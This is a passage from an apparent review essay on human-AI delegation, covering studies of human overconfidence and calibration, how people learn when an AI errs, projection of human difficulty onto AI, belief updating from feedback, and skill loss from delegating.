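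This looks like what Fügener and colleagues found, but with newer AI and people who had relevant experience. But the harder loans were an especially severe test. Random guessing would have been right half the time, so 46% accuracy suggests that many of these loans looked like the opposite of what they were. Participants never learned the outcomes, so it is hard to see how they could have recognised such loans.

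Some participants in both experiments first saw charts of how the AI generally weighed each feature of an apartment or loan. The charts lowered their confidence but did not significantly improve their own predictions. The real estate agents' overestimate fell from 43 points to 29, and they delegated 54% of the apartments to the AI instead of 41%. The average error of the final predictions fell from about €335,000 to €184,000, though the AI alone would have been off by €114,000. In the loan experiment, confidence fell more on the harder loans, so the gap in confidence between easier and harder loans widened from about 2 points to 5. Von Zahn and colleagues found that these effects occurred mainly when the charts showed the AI reasoning differently from the participant. People can therefore become somewhat better judges of their own ability without feedback on their answers, but these participants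 remained overconfident.

### Who gains from an AI's advice

When people see the AI's answer before deciding, they also have to judge how much weight to give their own. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) tested whether people who know how accurate they are gain more from such advice. They showed 732 people in the United States 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person pictured was over 21. Half of those pictured were. The AI was a neural network from 2018 that estimates age from faces.

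Of the 732 participants, 493 saw the AI's probability alongside half of the photographs, in separate blocks of 20, and the other 239 never saw it. Those who saw it knew that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best, and that its probabilities were calibrated. No participants learned the correct answers during the task.

The researchers used the photographs that everyone judged without help to measure ability and calibration. Ability was the share of photographs a person got right, counting any probability above 50% as a "yes". They based calibration on the difference between confidence and ability:

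net confidence = average confidence − share right

calibration = −|net confidence|

Confidence here is the probability the person gave to the answer they thought more likely, so someone who put the chance of "over 21" at 30% was 70% confident in "under 21". A positive net confidence means the person was overconfident, and a calibration of zero is perfect.

These two measures overlap, because at any given level of confidence a less accurate person is more overconfident. To separate them, Caplin and colleagues estimated how the benefit of having the AI varied with each while holding the other constant. On average, the AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. The gain was smaller for people of higher ability. Among people of equal ability, it was about 1.4 points larger for each standard deviation of better calibration. The estimates imply the following gains for people one standard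 deviation above or below average on each measure:

| Ability | Calibration | Gain from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 9.7 points |
| Low | Low | 7.0 points |
| High | High | 5.4 points |
| High | Low | 2.7 points |

People who were not very good at the task but knew it gained the most from the AI. Calibration made almost no difference to people who never had the AI, which suggests that it wasn't just a proxy for ability. The result also barely changed when the researchers controlled for scores on a short intelligence test. *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, the version published in 2025, reports the same findings.

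More confident people lost more on photographs where the AI was right, and less confident people lost more where it was wrong. Similarly, a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju found that those who overestimated themselves tended to under-rely on the AI, according to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026). When Caplin and colleagues' participants worked alone, about 80% of them were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points.

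Caplin and colleagues then estimated how perfect calibration would affect the gap in accuracy between people at the 75th and 25th percentiles. The AI reduced this gap by 34%, from 5.84 points to 3.86. They estimate that if everyone had been perfectly calibrated, the AI would have reduced it by 61%, to 2.30 points. Without the AI, perfect calibration would have left the gap almost unchanged. The extra reduction arises because people of low ability, who have the most to gain from the AI, also tended to be the worst calibrated.

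This calculation may not predict what training would do, because the researchers decided at random who had the AI but not who was well calibrated, and well-calibrated people may use advice better for other reasons. The calculation also concerns inequality between people, not whether teams beat the AI. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone, and 68% of those who had its help did worse than they would have by always following it.

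Their measure of calibration compares only averages, so it also leaves out part of what complementarity awareness requires. P in the earlier example would get a perfect score, and Q, who could tell A cases from B cases, would get a worse one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people use advice better when they know how good they are in general. Fügener and colleagues come closer to testing whether people know which cases they can handle.

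### Overconfidence and the comparison with an AI

Psychologists have studied such errors for decades, but they have used "overconfidence" to mean several different things. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) distinguish overestimation (thinking you did better than you did), overplacement (wrongly thinking you did better than other people) and overprecision (being too sure of your beliefs). A student can make one of these errors without the others, for example by overestimating a poor score while wrongly believing that most of the class did better.

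To measure all three at once, they had 82 students take 18 ten-question trivia quizzes. After each quiz, the students estimated their own score and the score of a randomly chosen earlier participant.

| Quiz | Average score | Average estimate of own score | Error in placing oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.9 | 8.6 | 0.5 too high |
| Medium | 5.9 | 5.9 | About right |
| Hard | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 too low |

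The last column compares how far ahead of the other participant students thought they were with how far ahead they actually were. Students overestimated their own scores on hard quizzes and underestimated them on easy ones, a pattern known as the hard-easy effect. They made the opposite errors when comparing themselves with the other participant, placing themselves too low on hard quizzes and too high on easy ones.

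Moore and Healy explain this without assuming that people want to flatter themselves. After a quiz, people have only an imperfect impression of how they did, so a sensible estimate combines it with what they expected beforehand:

estimate = w × expected score + (1 − w) × impression

The weight w is larger when the impression is less reliable. The estimate will be too high if the quiz was harder than expected and too low if it was easier. People know even less about others' scores than their own, so they rely more on their expectations when estimating those scores. After a hard quiz, they therefore overestimate others more than themselves and conclude that they did worse than others.

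The same reasoning may explain why confidence varies so little with difficulty in the delegation experiments. If people can't tell much from a hard case, their confidence will stay close to their general expectation. Whether this leads to a bad decision depends on the AI's accuracy. In the A/B example, the person is right on 90% of A cases and 50% of B cases, and knows only that the AI averages 75%. Suppose they expect to be right 85% of the time and give this expectation 80% weight. Their confidence will be 86% on A and 78% on B, so they will keep every case, and joint accuracy will be 70%. If they expected 60%, their confidence would be 66% and 58%, and they would delegate everything. Either way, they are more confident on A than on B, but both figures are on the same side of the AI's 75%.

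People's general expectations of their own ability seem to persist when they judge individual cases. In *Believing vs. Achieving*, Spitzer and Holstein (2026) asked 240 people how well they and an AI could judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, then had them rate both again on each case before deciding whether to delegate it. People's prior beliefs about their own ability strongly influenced their ratings on individual cases, even when they had information about the data and the AI's performance. Differences between the general beliefs and the case-by-case ratings had a larger effect on how much people delegated than on the team's performance. The study was exploratory, so its results need confirmation.

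Overplacement is less directly relevant because it concerns comparisons with other people, not with an AI. But people usually know less about an AI's performance than about their own, so Moore and Healy's theory might apply to it as well. If so, people facing a task harder than they expected would overestimate themselves but overestimate the AI even more, and would delegate too much. Their overestimates of themselves alone would suggest that they delegate too little. On an easy task, the theory would predict too little delegation. Von Zahn and colleagues' results are compatible with this idea. Participants expected the AI to beat them by 16 points in the apartment task, where few of them did well, and by only 5.5 points in the loan task. This difference could also arise because people consider pricing apartments more suitable for a machine than judging whether a borrower will repay.

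Overprecision is harder to isolate in research on AI. Most studies ask how confident people are in each answer, and Moore and Healy point out that this can't separate overprecision from overestimation. Someone who is 95% sure of an answer that has a 70% chance of being right is both too sure of it and too optimistic about their performance. The trivia experiment asked about whole quizzes instead, and students gave a probability for each possible score. From these, Moore and Healy worked out the range that each student was about 90% sure contained their true score. It did so only 73% of the time. Overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty, and Moore and Healy's theory doesn't explain it. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) likewise describes probabilities too close to 0% or 100% as the most common form of human miscalibration. When people compare themselves with an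 AI, this error would lead them to keep cases they should delegate and to give too little weight to advice that contradicts them.

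## What people believe about the AI's strengths and errors

People who know their own accuracy still need to know the AI's. Otherwise, like Q in the earlier example, they may delegate hard cases to an AI that is even worse at them. To avoid this, they need a mental model of the AI, meaning a set of beliefs about which cases it gets right. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the rule that separates an AI's right answers from its wrong ones the "error boundary". They tested how simple and consistent this rule must be for people to learn it.

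### Learning when an AI fails

Workers on Mechanical Turk played a game in which they inspected objects on an imaginary assembly line. An AI called Marvin recommended labeling each object "defective" or "not defective". Workers could accept the label or press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16, so it paid to accept only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The correct labels were random, so nobody could get better at the task itself. Workers could only learn when to trust Marvin, from the payoff they saw after each choice.

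In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker's log shows that she first learned to overrule Marvin on small red circles, then on small blue ones, and worked out that color made no difference only after another costly mistake. Most of her wrong decisions came before about the 45th object.

Workers scored higher when Marvin's errors fitted one combination of features, such as red squares, than when they fitted two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores generally fell when the objects had more visible features, because workers had more possible rules to consider. Workers failed most clearly when Marvin's errors were inconsistent. The payoffs in the third column follow from the error rates.

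| Marvin's errors on objects that fit the rule | Errors on other objects | Average payoff for accepting on other objects | Share of workers choosing correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 4 cents | Rose toward 100% |
| 85% | 0% | 4 cents | Rose toward 100% |
| 70% | 0% | 4 cents | Rose toward 100% |
| 85% | 15% | 1 cent | Stayed near 50% |

People could cope with an AI that was sometimes right where they expected it to fail, but not with one that also failed where they expected it to be right. Poor learning may not fully explain this, because some workers may have understood the rule and decided that accepting the AI's answer wasn't worth the risk. In the last version, a worker who always pressed "compute" gave up only 1 cent per object outside the rule and avoided a 16-cent loss about one time in seven. The experiment had only 25 workers per condition, and the researchers dropped the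 lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless participants, which probably makes people look like better learners than they are.

Still, most real AI systems are more like the last version than the others. The AI in the A/B example is wrong on 30% of A cases and 20% of B cases, so seeing a single error teaches people little about which type it handles better.

### When an update breaks what users have learned

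An AI can also change after people have learned what errors it makes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy whether patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and the doctor keeps trusting it for them.

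They tested this in the same game, over 150 objects. After the 75th, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the new errors were a subset of the old ones. If Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, for example, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. These workers' scores improved. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had got right before the update. They scored lower than they would have with the old, less accurate version, because they had to relearn when Marvin was wrong.

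Bansal and colleagues tested whether ordinary retraining causes such changes by training classifiers to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. They measured compatibility as the share of the old classifier's correct predictions that the new one also got right. This ranged from 40% to 76%, although the new classifiers were all better overall. The increase in training data was unusually large, so routine updates may cause less disruption. Penalizing new errors during training made the classifiers more compatible, at first with little loss of accuracy.

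In the game, the "compute" button was always right, so the workers' contribution never lost its value. Outside the game, an update can also remove the person's advantage over the AI. Suppose the AI in the A/B example improves from 70% to 95% on type A and drops from 80% to 65% on type B. Its average rises from 75% to 80%. A person who still keeps A and delegates B now gets 77.5% instead of 85%. The AI is now better than the person on both types, so the best possible result is 80%, and only 2.5 points of the 7.5-point loss come from outdated beliefs.

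### Generalizing from a few answers

Unlike Marvin, which had one task and a handful of visible features, a language model can attempt almost any task, so users see it answer a few questions and guess how it will do on the rest. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalization function" for a person's belief that a model will answer question x correctly, given how it answered another question x′.

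Such guesses can make a better model less useful. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question, but a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem may reasonably conclude that it can do all of mathematics. If they then ask it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it will be right on 67%, while a user who gives the first model only arithmetic will get only correct answers.

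In a survey on how people generalize from a language model's answers, participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw its response to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey did not name any particular model. It collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned to predict fairly well from the wording of the two questions which pairs would change people's estimates, with an AUC of 0.81.

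For 10,000 new pairs, BERT predicted a 46% chance that people would change their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. Difficulty also seemed to matter. A right answer to a basic question about color gave people little reason to think a model could handle complex chemistry, but a wrong answer made them doubt that it could.

Vafa and colleagues then compared the predicted beliefs with the actual answers of eight models, including GPT-4. Their comparison counts wrong answers more heavily for more cautious users. For a user who relies on a model whenever they think it is at least 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best of the eight, scoring 0.569 out of 1. For a user who requires 99%, it matched them worst, scoring 0.379. They conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

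That reversal is small, however. At the 99% threshold, the best score was only 0.392, for Alpaca, a much weaker model. The score at this threshold depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the wrong answers, and for both GPT-4 and Alpaca they would have thought such answers a little over 60% likely to be right. The question pairs were also random, so in most of them people would have learned nothing about one question from seeing the answer to the other. The comparison therefore mainly reflects what people expected beforehand, but it does show that they would have trusted GPT-4's wrong answers about as much as Alpaca's.

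### Assuming that hard for people means hard for AI

The color and chemistry example suggests that people rank questions by how hard they find them. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. To test it, they gave 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests to people online and to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. People got 67% right and ChatGPT got 82%. ChatGPT's errors were almost unrelated to how hard the problems were for people. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including ones that nearly everyone could solve.

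Another 911 people then attempted ten of the problems each and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. A further 222 made the same estimates for a randomly chosen person. On average, people gave ChatGPT an 80% chance, which was almost exactly right. But they gave it about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, when the true figure was close to 80% on both. Like P's beliefs about their own ability in the earlier example, these estimates were accurate overall but did not help predict individual cases.

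Projection also affects what people learn from each answer. In an invented example, strong students solve 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while weak students solve 70% and 20%. Weak students are then six times as likely as strong ones to fail an easy problem, but only twice as likely to fail a hard one, so failing an easy problem is strong evidence that a student is weak. We learn much less from the same failure by an AI that fails a fifth of problems whatever their difficulty.

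Participants reasoned about ChatGPT as if it were a student. Seeing it solve a very hard problem raised their estimate for another problem by about 13 points more than seeing it solve a very easy one. Seeing it fail an easy problem lowered their estimate by about 5 points more than seeing it fail a hard one. Both figures come from fitted trends.

This reasoning fails when the AI gets easy cases wrong and hard ones right. Suppose the person in the A/B example knows their own accuracy, 90% on A and 50% on B, and knows that the AI averages 75%. If they assume that the AI also finds A easier, they might estimate its accuracy at 93% on A and 57% on B. It then seems better than they are on both types, so they delegate everything, and joint accuracy is 75% instead of the 85% they could reach by splitting the work. If they see it get a few A cases wrong, they may decide that it is worse than they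 are at everything, handle every case themselves and get 70%.

Dreyfuss and Raux prove a version of this result. Someone who judges how hard tasks are for an AI entirely by how hard they are for humans will never settle on using it for only one of two tasks, however many results they see. They always take better performance on one task as a sign of greater ability, and therefore expect better performance on the other.

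They tested the prediction in August 2024. Participants assigned 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a random person or an AI, and saw whether their choice got each one right. People were right 78% of the time on the easier half of the problems and 23% of the time on the harder half. The AI was right 66% of the time on both. The best policy was to give the easier problems to people and the harder ones to the AI, for an accuracy of 72%.

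| Final choice | AI called "Morgan", described in human terms | AI described as a "black box" |
|---|---|---|
| AI for the harder problems only (best) | 55% | 73% |
| AI for everything | 34% | 15% |

These percentages are imprecise because there were only 59 and 58 participants. In an earlier sample of 309, the "black box" description also reduced the share who used the AI for everything, but it did not increase the share who made the best choice. Many of those participants seem to have misjudged which problems people found hard, so the researchers labeled the problems "grade school" and "high school" in the second sample. More than half of participants found the best policy even with "Morgan", so most people evidently don't project completely. Participants were also choosing between an AI and a stranger, so they did not have to judge their own ability.

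*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports people's answers to questions about themselves, other people and AI agents. Participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. They also tended to overestimate the AI relative to themselves.

Projection, or assuming that an AI struggles with the same things people do, is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else about a system, and it sometimes works. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that poor lighting, motion blur and partly hidden objects cause trouble for image-recognition systems, and that people can often predict which images an AI will misclassify. But it also points to errors that nobody would expect, and knowing what people find difficult doesn't help predict those.

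### Trust before and after seeing errors

Two well-known lines of research seem to conflict on whether people trust algorithms too little or too much. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) coined the term "algorithm aversion" after finding that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform a human. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people gave more weight to the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person, which they called "algorithm appreciation."

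The two findings are compatible if people start with high expectations and then see mistakes. The appreciation experiments generally gave participants no record of the algorithm's errors, while the aversion experiments showed participants how it had performed. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, 43% of all estimates for ChatGPT were exactly 100%, compared with 14% for a person. Anyone who expects perfection will be disappointed by the first error. The two sets of experiments also measured different outcomes, and people can give an algorithm's advice considerable weight but still refuse to let it decide alone.

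It can be rational to react more to errors than to successes. If someone thinks an AI is right 80% of the time, a failure should change their estimate about four times as much as a success, because they already expected it to succeed. But people also react to features of an error that may be weak evidence of the AI's general accuracy.

Dreyfuss and Raux showed this with a chatbot that gives advice to parents. In their study, 905 current or expecting parents read real conversations in which the chatbot had misunderstood the question. Other parents had rated these answers equally useless, but some misunderstandings were more natural than others. Asked which car seat to buy, for example, a chatbot might explain where in the car to install one or, less naturally, recommend a brand of baby food. Participants' estimates of the chatbot's performance fell 80% further after the less natural errors.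 Afterwards, 39% of those who saw the less natural errors chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more natural ones, although most of the chatbot's answers were very useful.

How people see an AI compared with themselves also matters. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge whether short accounts of events such as car accidents were true. Participants saw a fictitious AI's judgments, which they knew were right either 54% or 89% of the time, and gave their own on the same scale, from certainly a lie to certainly true.

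People who thought they had outperformed the AI departed further from its judgments, with a moderate correlation of 0.34. It is unclear which led to the other, because participants compared themselves with the AI only after the task, and some may have concluded that they were better because they had so often disagreed with it. Those with the 89% version rated themselves slightly above the AI, averaging 5.95 on a scale from 1 (the AI did better) to 10 (I did better), although earlier research finds that ordinary people detect lies no better than chance.

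This reduced their accuracy with the 89% version. Their ratings distinguished true accounts from lies with an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the AI alone. With the 54% version, the AUCs were 0.57 and 0.54, not a significant difference.

Loconte and colleagues also report that people's ratings differed more from the AI's when the AI was more confident, especially when it classified an account as a lie. They suggest that people may be reluctant to accuse someone of lying. But a participant who ignored the AI and rated every account as probably true would produce much the same pattern, because that rating is further from a confident accusation than from a hesitant one. The result is therefore weak evidence that the AI's confidence itself makes people less willing to follow it.

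People thus favored themselves in detecting lies, but rated ChatGPT above other people in mathematics. The participants in von Zahn and colleagues' experiments likewise expected an AI to beat them at pricing apartments. Neither general trust nor general distrust of AI explains all three results. People seem to have ideas about which tasks suit a machine, and these ideas can lead them to overrate or underrate it.

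### Knowledge of current models

There is little direct evidence on whether users know the uneven strengths of recent language models, but projection did not end with ChatGPT 3.5. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that when people predicted GPT-4o's choices in a set of decision problems, their average predictions were closer to people's own choices than to the model's. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate the benefits of using AI for simple tasks that they need little help with, such as naming an Olympic medalist.

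Behavior is harder to interpret as evidence of what people believe. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to create advertisements with either another person or an AI agent that could write text and choose or generate images. Teams with an agent produced better text, and all-human teams produced better images. People delegated 17% more work to agents than to human partners, and those who delegated more had better text but not better images. These results don't show whether people knew that writing was the agent's strength, because they would have benefited from delegating the writing either way.

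What users learn about an AI may soon be out of date. Dreyfuss and Raux left out problems that relied on pictures because ChatGPT could not process images in August 2023, but updates soon removed that limit. Their finding that ChatGPT failed a fifth of school mathematics problems is also out of date, although the way people reason about an AI's errors may change more slowly than the errors themselves.

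As an AI improves, its remaining errors also become harder to learn. If it is wrong on 20% of cases, a person who checks 45 answers will see about nine errors. If it is wrong on 2%, they must check 450 answers to see as many. At five answers a day, that takes three months, and the developer may well have replaced the model by then.

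## What performance feedback can and cannot reveal

People can correct wrong beliefs about themselves or an AI if they see how each has performed. Nobody can be expected to learn more from this feedback than it contains, so it helps to work out what an ideal learner could infer from it before asking how well people learn from it.

### Updating a belief about accuracy

A common way to calculate this is the beta-binomial model, which treats a person's existing belief as if it came from a number of imaginary past cases. Suppose someone believes they are right with probability m and holds this belief with the weight of n₀ cases. If they then learn that they got s out of n real cases right, their estimate should become

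new estimate = (n₀ × m + s) / (n₀ + n)

This has the same form as Moore and Healy's formula for quiz scores, except that the weight on the old belief is n₀ / (n₀ + n), which shrinks as results accumulate.

Suppose the person in the A/B example believes they are right on 80% of cases of each type, as firmly as if they had already seen themselves get 8 of 10 right. They know that the AI averages 75%, so they keep every case, and joint accuracy is 70%. They then learn that they got 15 of 30 type B cases right. Their estimate for type B should fall to (8 + 15) / (10 + 30), or 57.5%, and they should start delegating those cases. If they still believe they are right on 80% of type A cases, they will keep those, and joint accuracy will rise to 85%.

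If they instead learn only that they got 21 of 30 mixed cases right, their estimate of their overall accuracy should fall to (8 + 21) / 40, or 72.5%, but they learn nothing about how their accuracy differs between A and B. Since 72.5% is below the AI's 75%, they should delegate everything, which raises joint accuracy to only 75%. Both pieces of feedback are accurate and cover 30 cases, but the first raises joint accuracy by 15 points and the second by 5.

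The result also depends on how firmly people hold their original beliefs. If someone held the 80% estimate as firmly as if it came from 200 cases, the 30 type B results would lower it only to 76%, and they would still keep those cases. Someone who assumes that skill at A and skill at B are correlated would also lower their estimate for A, perhaps by enough to start delegating the cases they are good at.

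Real people seem to learn more slowly than they should under this model. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked 240 people to work through ten cases each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about images. For each case, participants either answered themselves or let a simulated AI answer. The AI was right on 30% of the grammar cases, 60% of the travel cases and 90% of the image questions. After each case, participants saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, then estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

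To measure how firmly people held their initial beliefs, the researchers asked what their estimate would be if the AI's next answer were right, and what it would be if the answer were wrong. In the beta-binomial model, the gap between the two estimates is 1 / (n₀ + 1), where n₀ is the weight of the initial belief in cases, so a gap of 9 points implies a weight of about 10 cases. Participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but only 52% as much as they should have under the model, given their own initial beliefs.

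That figure may exaggerate how slowly people learn. It uses fewer than half of the trials, because many answers to the hypothetical questions were inconsistent or unusable, and any errors in the remaining answers would tend to lower the figure. But looser rules for including trials gave similar results. An average of about half the recommended change could also mean either that people make half the change every time, or that they make all of it half the time and otherwise ignore the feedback. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) therefore separates the analysis of whether feedback changes a reported belief at all from the analysis of how far the belief moves.

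Participants also carried their beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher they rated it at the end of a task, they rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. But participants knew they were using the same AI, and it is reasonable to think that a system that does well at one task may do well at another. That assumption was unhelpful here only because the researchers had set the AI's accuracy for each task.

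### How many cases it takes

Even an ideal learner needs enough cases to distinguish a real difference in accuracy from luck. If a person and an AI answer the same cases and make errors independently of each other, the number of cases needed is approximately

n = 7.85 × [h(1 − h) + a(1 − a)] / (h − a)²

where h and a are their true accuracies. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a test at the 5% significance level. The following figures are illustrations calculated from this formula, not experimental results.

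| Accuracies compared | Cases that both must answer |
|---|---|
| 75% and 70% | About 1,250 |
| 52% and 70% | About 110 |
| 95% and 70% | About 32 |

Published experiments have a median of 30 trials, which is barely enough for the last of these comparisons. If one party's true accuracy is 75% and the other's is 70%, the less accurate party would score higher over 30 cases about 28% of the time. A participant who finishes such an experiment wrong about who is more accurate may have reasoned well from what they saw.

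Learning who is better on each type of case can take less evidence than learning who is better overall. In the A/B example, the human and the AI are 5 points apart on average, but 20 points apart on type A and 30 points apart on type B. Detecting those differences would take about 59 A cases and 36 B cases. About 120 mixed cases would therefore be enough, provided that people recognise the types and keep separate scores. Someone who tracks only the two totals would need about ten times as many cases.

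However, a 5% significance test is a strict standard for everyday decisions. A person choosing between their own judgment and an AI's can go with whichever has done better so far. They will often choose wrongly when the two are close, but the wrong choice then lowers performance only slightly. Telling which is better also takes fewer cases if the two tend to fail on the same ones, because a chance run of hard or easy cases then affects both scores similarly.

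### Results that people never see

These calculations assume that the person learns how both they and the AI did on every case. In practice, what the person learns often depends on who handled the case.

| What the person does | Evidence about their own accuracy | Evidence about the AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates the case | None | Yes |
| Answers alone | Yes | None, unless they also see the AI's answer |
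| Answers, then sees the AI's answer | Yes | Yes |
| Sees the AI's answer, then decides | Unclear, because it may have influenced theirs | Yes |

The table applies only if people see the correct answer afterwards. Even then, someone who delegates all their B cases gets no further evidence about whether they are still worse than the AI at those cases.

The opposite can happen when people have to ask for the AI's help. In *Explaining Algorithm Aversion with Metacognitive Bandits* (Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2021), 40 students each judged 240 times which way a cloud of dots was moving. After each judgment, they could ask a simulated AI for advice and change their answer. When they didn't ask, they saw only whether their own answer was right. The students were right on 69% of their first judgments, compared with 81% for the AI. They asked for advice more often when they were unsure, but they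 asked less as the experiment went on, and some stopped asking after only a few trials.

To explain this, Kumar and colleagues simulated people who update their beliefs about themselves and the AI with the beta-binomial model. On each trial, a simulated person compares the highest accuracy that they and the AI could plausibly have, subtracts a small penalty for the time it takes to ask, and chooses the better option. All the simulated people started with the same beliefs, but some asked for advice throughout and others stopped early. One got a wrong answer on the first request and never asked again. Behavior that looks like distrust of algorithms can therefore come from reasonable learning after an unlucky start.

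The result depends heavily on the assumption that people start with almost no opinion of the AI. The simulated people started with an estimate of 50%, which had the weight of a fifth of a case, so one error cut it to 8%. If someone started with an estimate of 80% and the weight of 10 cases, one error would cut it only to 73%. The researchers also compared only the general pattern of requests with the students' behavior and did not fit the model to individuals, so we don't know how many students stopped for this reason.

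Outside the laboratory, a decision can determine whether anyone learns the correct answer. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, model someone such as a doctor who gets an AI's recommendation on whether to perform a biopsy. The doctor learns whether the AI was right only if they perform the biopsy. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias, and prove that under some conditions the doctor never learns who is better and keeps overruling the AI regularly without ever dismissing it. The doctor may also come to believe, wrongly, that the AI is better.

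Suppose, for example, that the doctor performs a biopsy only when they and the AI both recommend one. Every biopsy then shows that both were right or both were wrong, so even a thousand biopsies would not show which of them is more accurate. Only the cases where they disagree could show that, and the doctor never learns how those turn out. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) relates this to the "selective labels" problem, in which outcomes are known only for cases where people made a particular decision. A bank, for example, learns whether the applicants it approved repay their loans, but not whether those it rejected would have.

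One remedy is to experiment by sometimes choosing the option that currently looks worse. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) treats delegation as a problem of learning through such experiments, and reports preliminary simulations in which a standard learning rule found the best way to delegate. It also points out that trial and error becomes less usable as the stakes rise. In the A/B example, a person who handled 36 type B cases alone to test their ability would get about 11 fewer right than the AI would. People can test themselves without this loss by recording their own answer before seeing the AI's, because they can still use the AI's answer. But this takes up much of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

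### When delegation changes the person's skill

People who delegate work to an AI get less practice, so their accuracy can change, although the discussion so far has treated it as fixed. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, observes that delegation determines both who does the current work and who gets the chance to learn from it. Heydari cites a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students did better while they had GPT-4, but worse than a control group once they lost it. A version of the same model set up as a tutor, with guidance from teachers, largely avoided this loss.

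Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model how skill and delegation affect each other over time. A person has a skill level θ between 0 and 1, and delegates a share p of their tasks to an AI with skill θₐ. The two change as follows:

change in skill = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

change in delegation = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

In the first equation, working alone raises skill, especially when there is much left to learn, and delegating lowers it at a rate set by Δ. In the second, (1 − θ)² and (1 − θₐ)² are the average losses from the person's work and the AI's, so the person delegates more whenever the AI does better than they do. The constant κ sets how quickly they adjust. The factors in front of the brackets keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

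If the share of tasks a person delegates (p) were fixed, their skill would settle at a single level. When p responds to performance, the person eventually either becomes fully skilled and stops delegating, or delegates everything and loses their skill, depending on where they start. With the model's default settings (θₐ = 0.5 and Δ = 2), someone who starts out exactly as skilled as the AI becomes fully skilled if they initially delegate less than a third of their tasks, and loses their skill if they initially delegate more.

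A better AI makes the second outcome more likely. If θₐ rises to 0.8, a person whose skill is 0.8 must start by delegating less than about 11% to avoid it, and anyone less skilled can't safely delegate more than that. Anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI performs better with it at first, but eventually does worse than if they had never used it.

People in this model always know whether they or the AI is currently better. They respond correctly to accurate feedback, but that feedback measures only present performance, not the skill they would have gained by practising. When people overestimate the AI, more of them end up unskilled. In Huang and Vishnoi's simulations, moderate random errors in how people compared themselves with the AI left the two outcomes and the boundary between them largely intact.

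The equations describe possible behavior and do not come from data on people. They also assume that anyone who works alone will eventually become perfect, so in the long run people who use the AI almost inevitably do worse than they would have without it. The model may be too optimistic in one respect, because it lets people who delegate nearly everything still compare themselves with the AI. In reality, they would have few recent results of their own. A person who got 27 of 30 A cases right and then delegated such cases for a year might still believe they were right 90% of the time. The beta-binomial model would give a similar estimate, since it weights old and new results equally.

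Practice also affects which cases people can handle. In a separate model, Heydari imagines 25 equally common types of problem. An AI can solve 20 of them and always fails on the other 5. A person can solve 10 of the 20 and 1 of the 5 at first, and practices until they can solve 17 types, for an unaided accuracy of 68%. They learn only types that the AI can solve if they let it lead, but can learn any type if they attempt every problem themselves first.

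| | AI-led practice | Independent practice |
|---|---|---|
| Types the person can solve | 17 | 17 |
| Of these, types the AI fails (average) | 1 | 2.7 |
| Value of using the AI alone on the next case | 80% | 80% |
| Value of the person also attempting it | 78.0% | 84.9% |

The last row subtracts 6 points for the person's effort. That effort is worth making after independent practice but not after AI-led practice. Both people would score 68% on a test of unaided accuracy, and neither could tell from that score whether they had anything to add.

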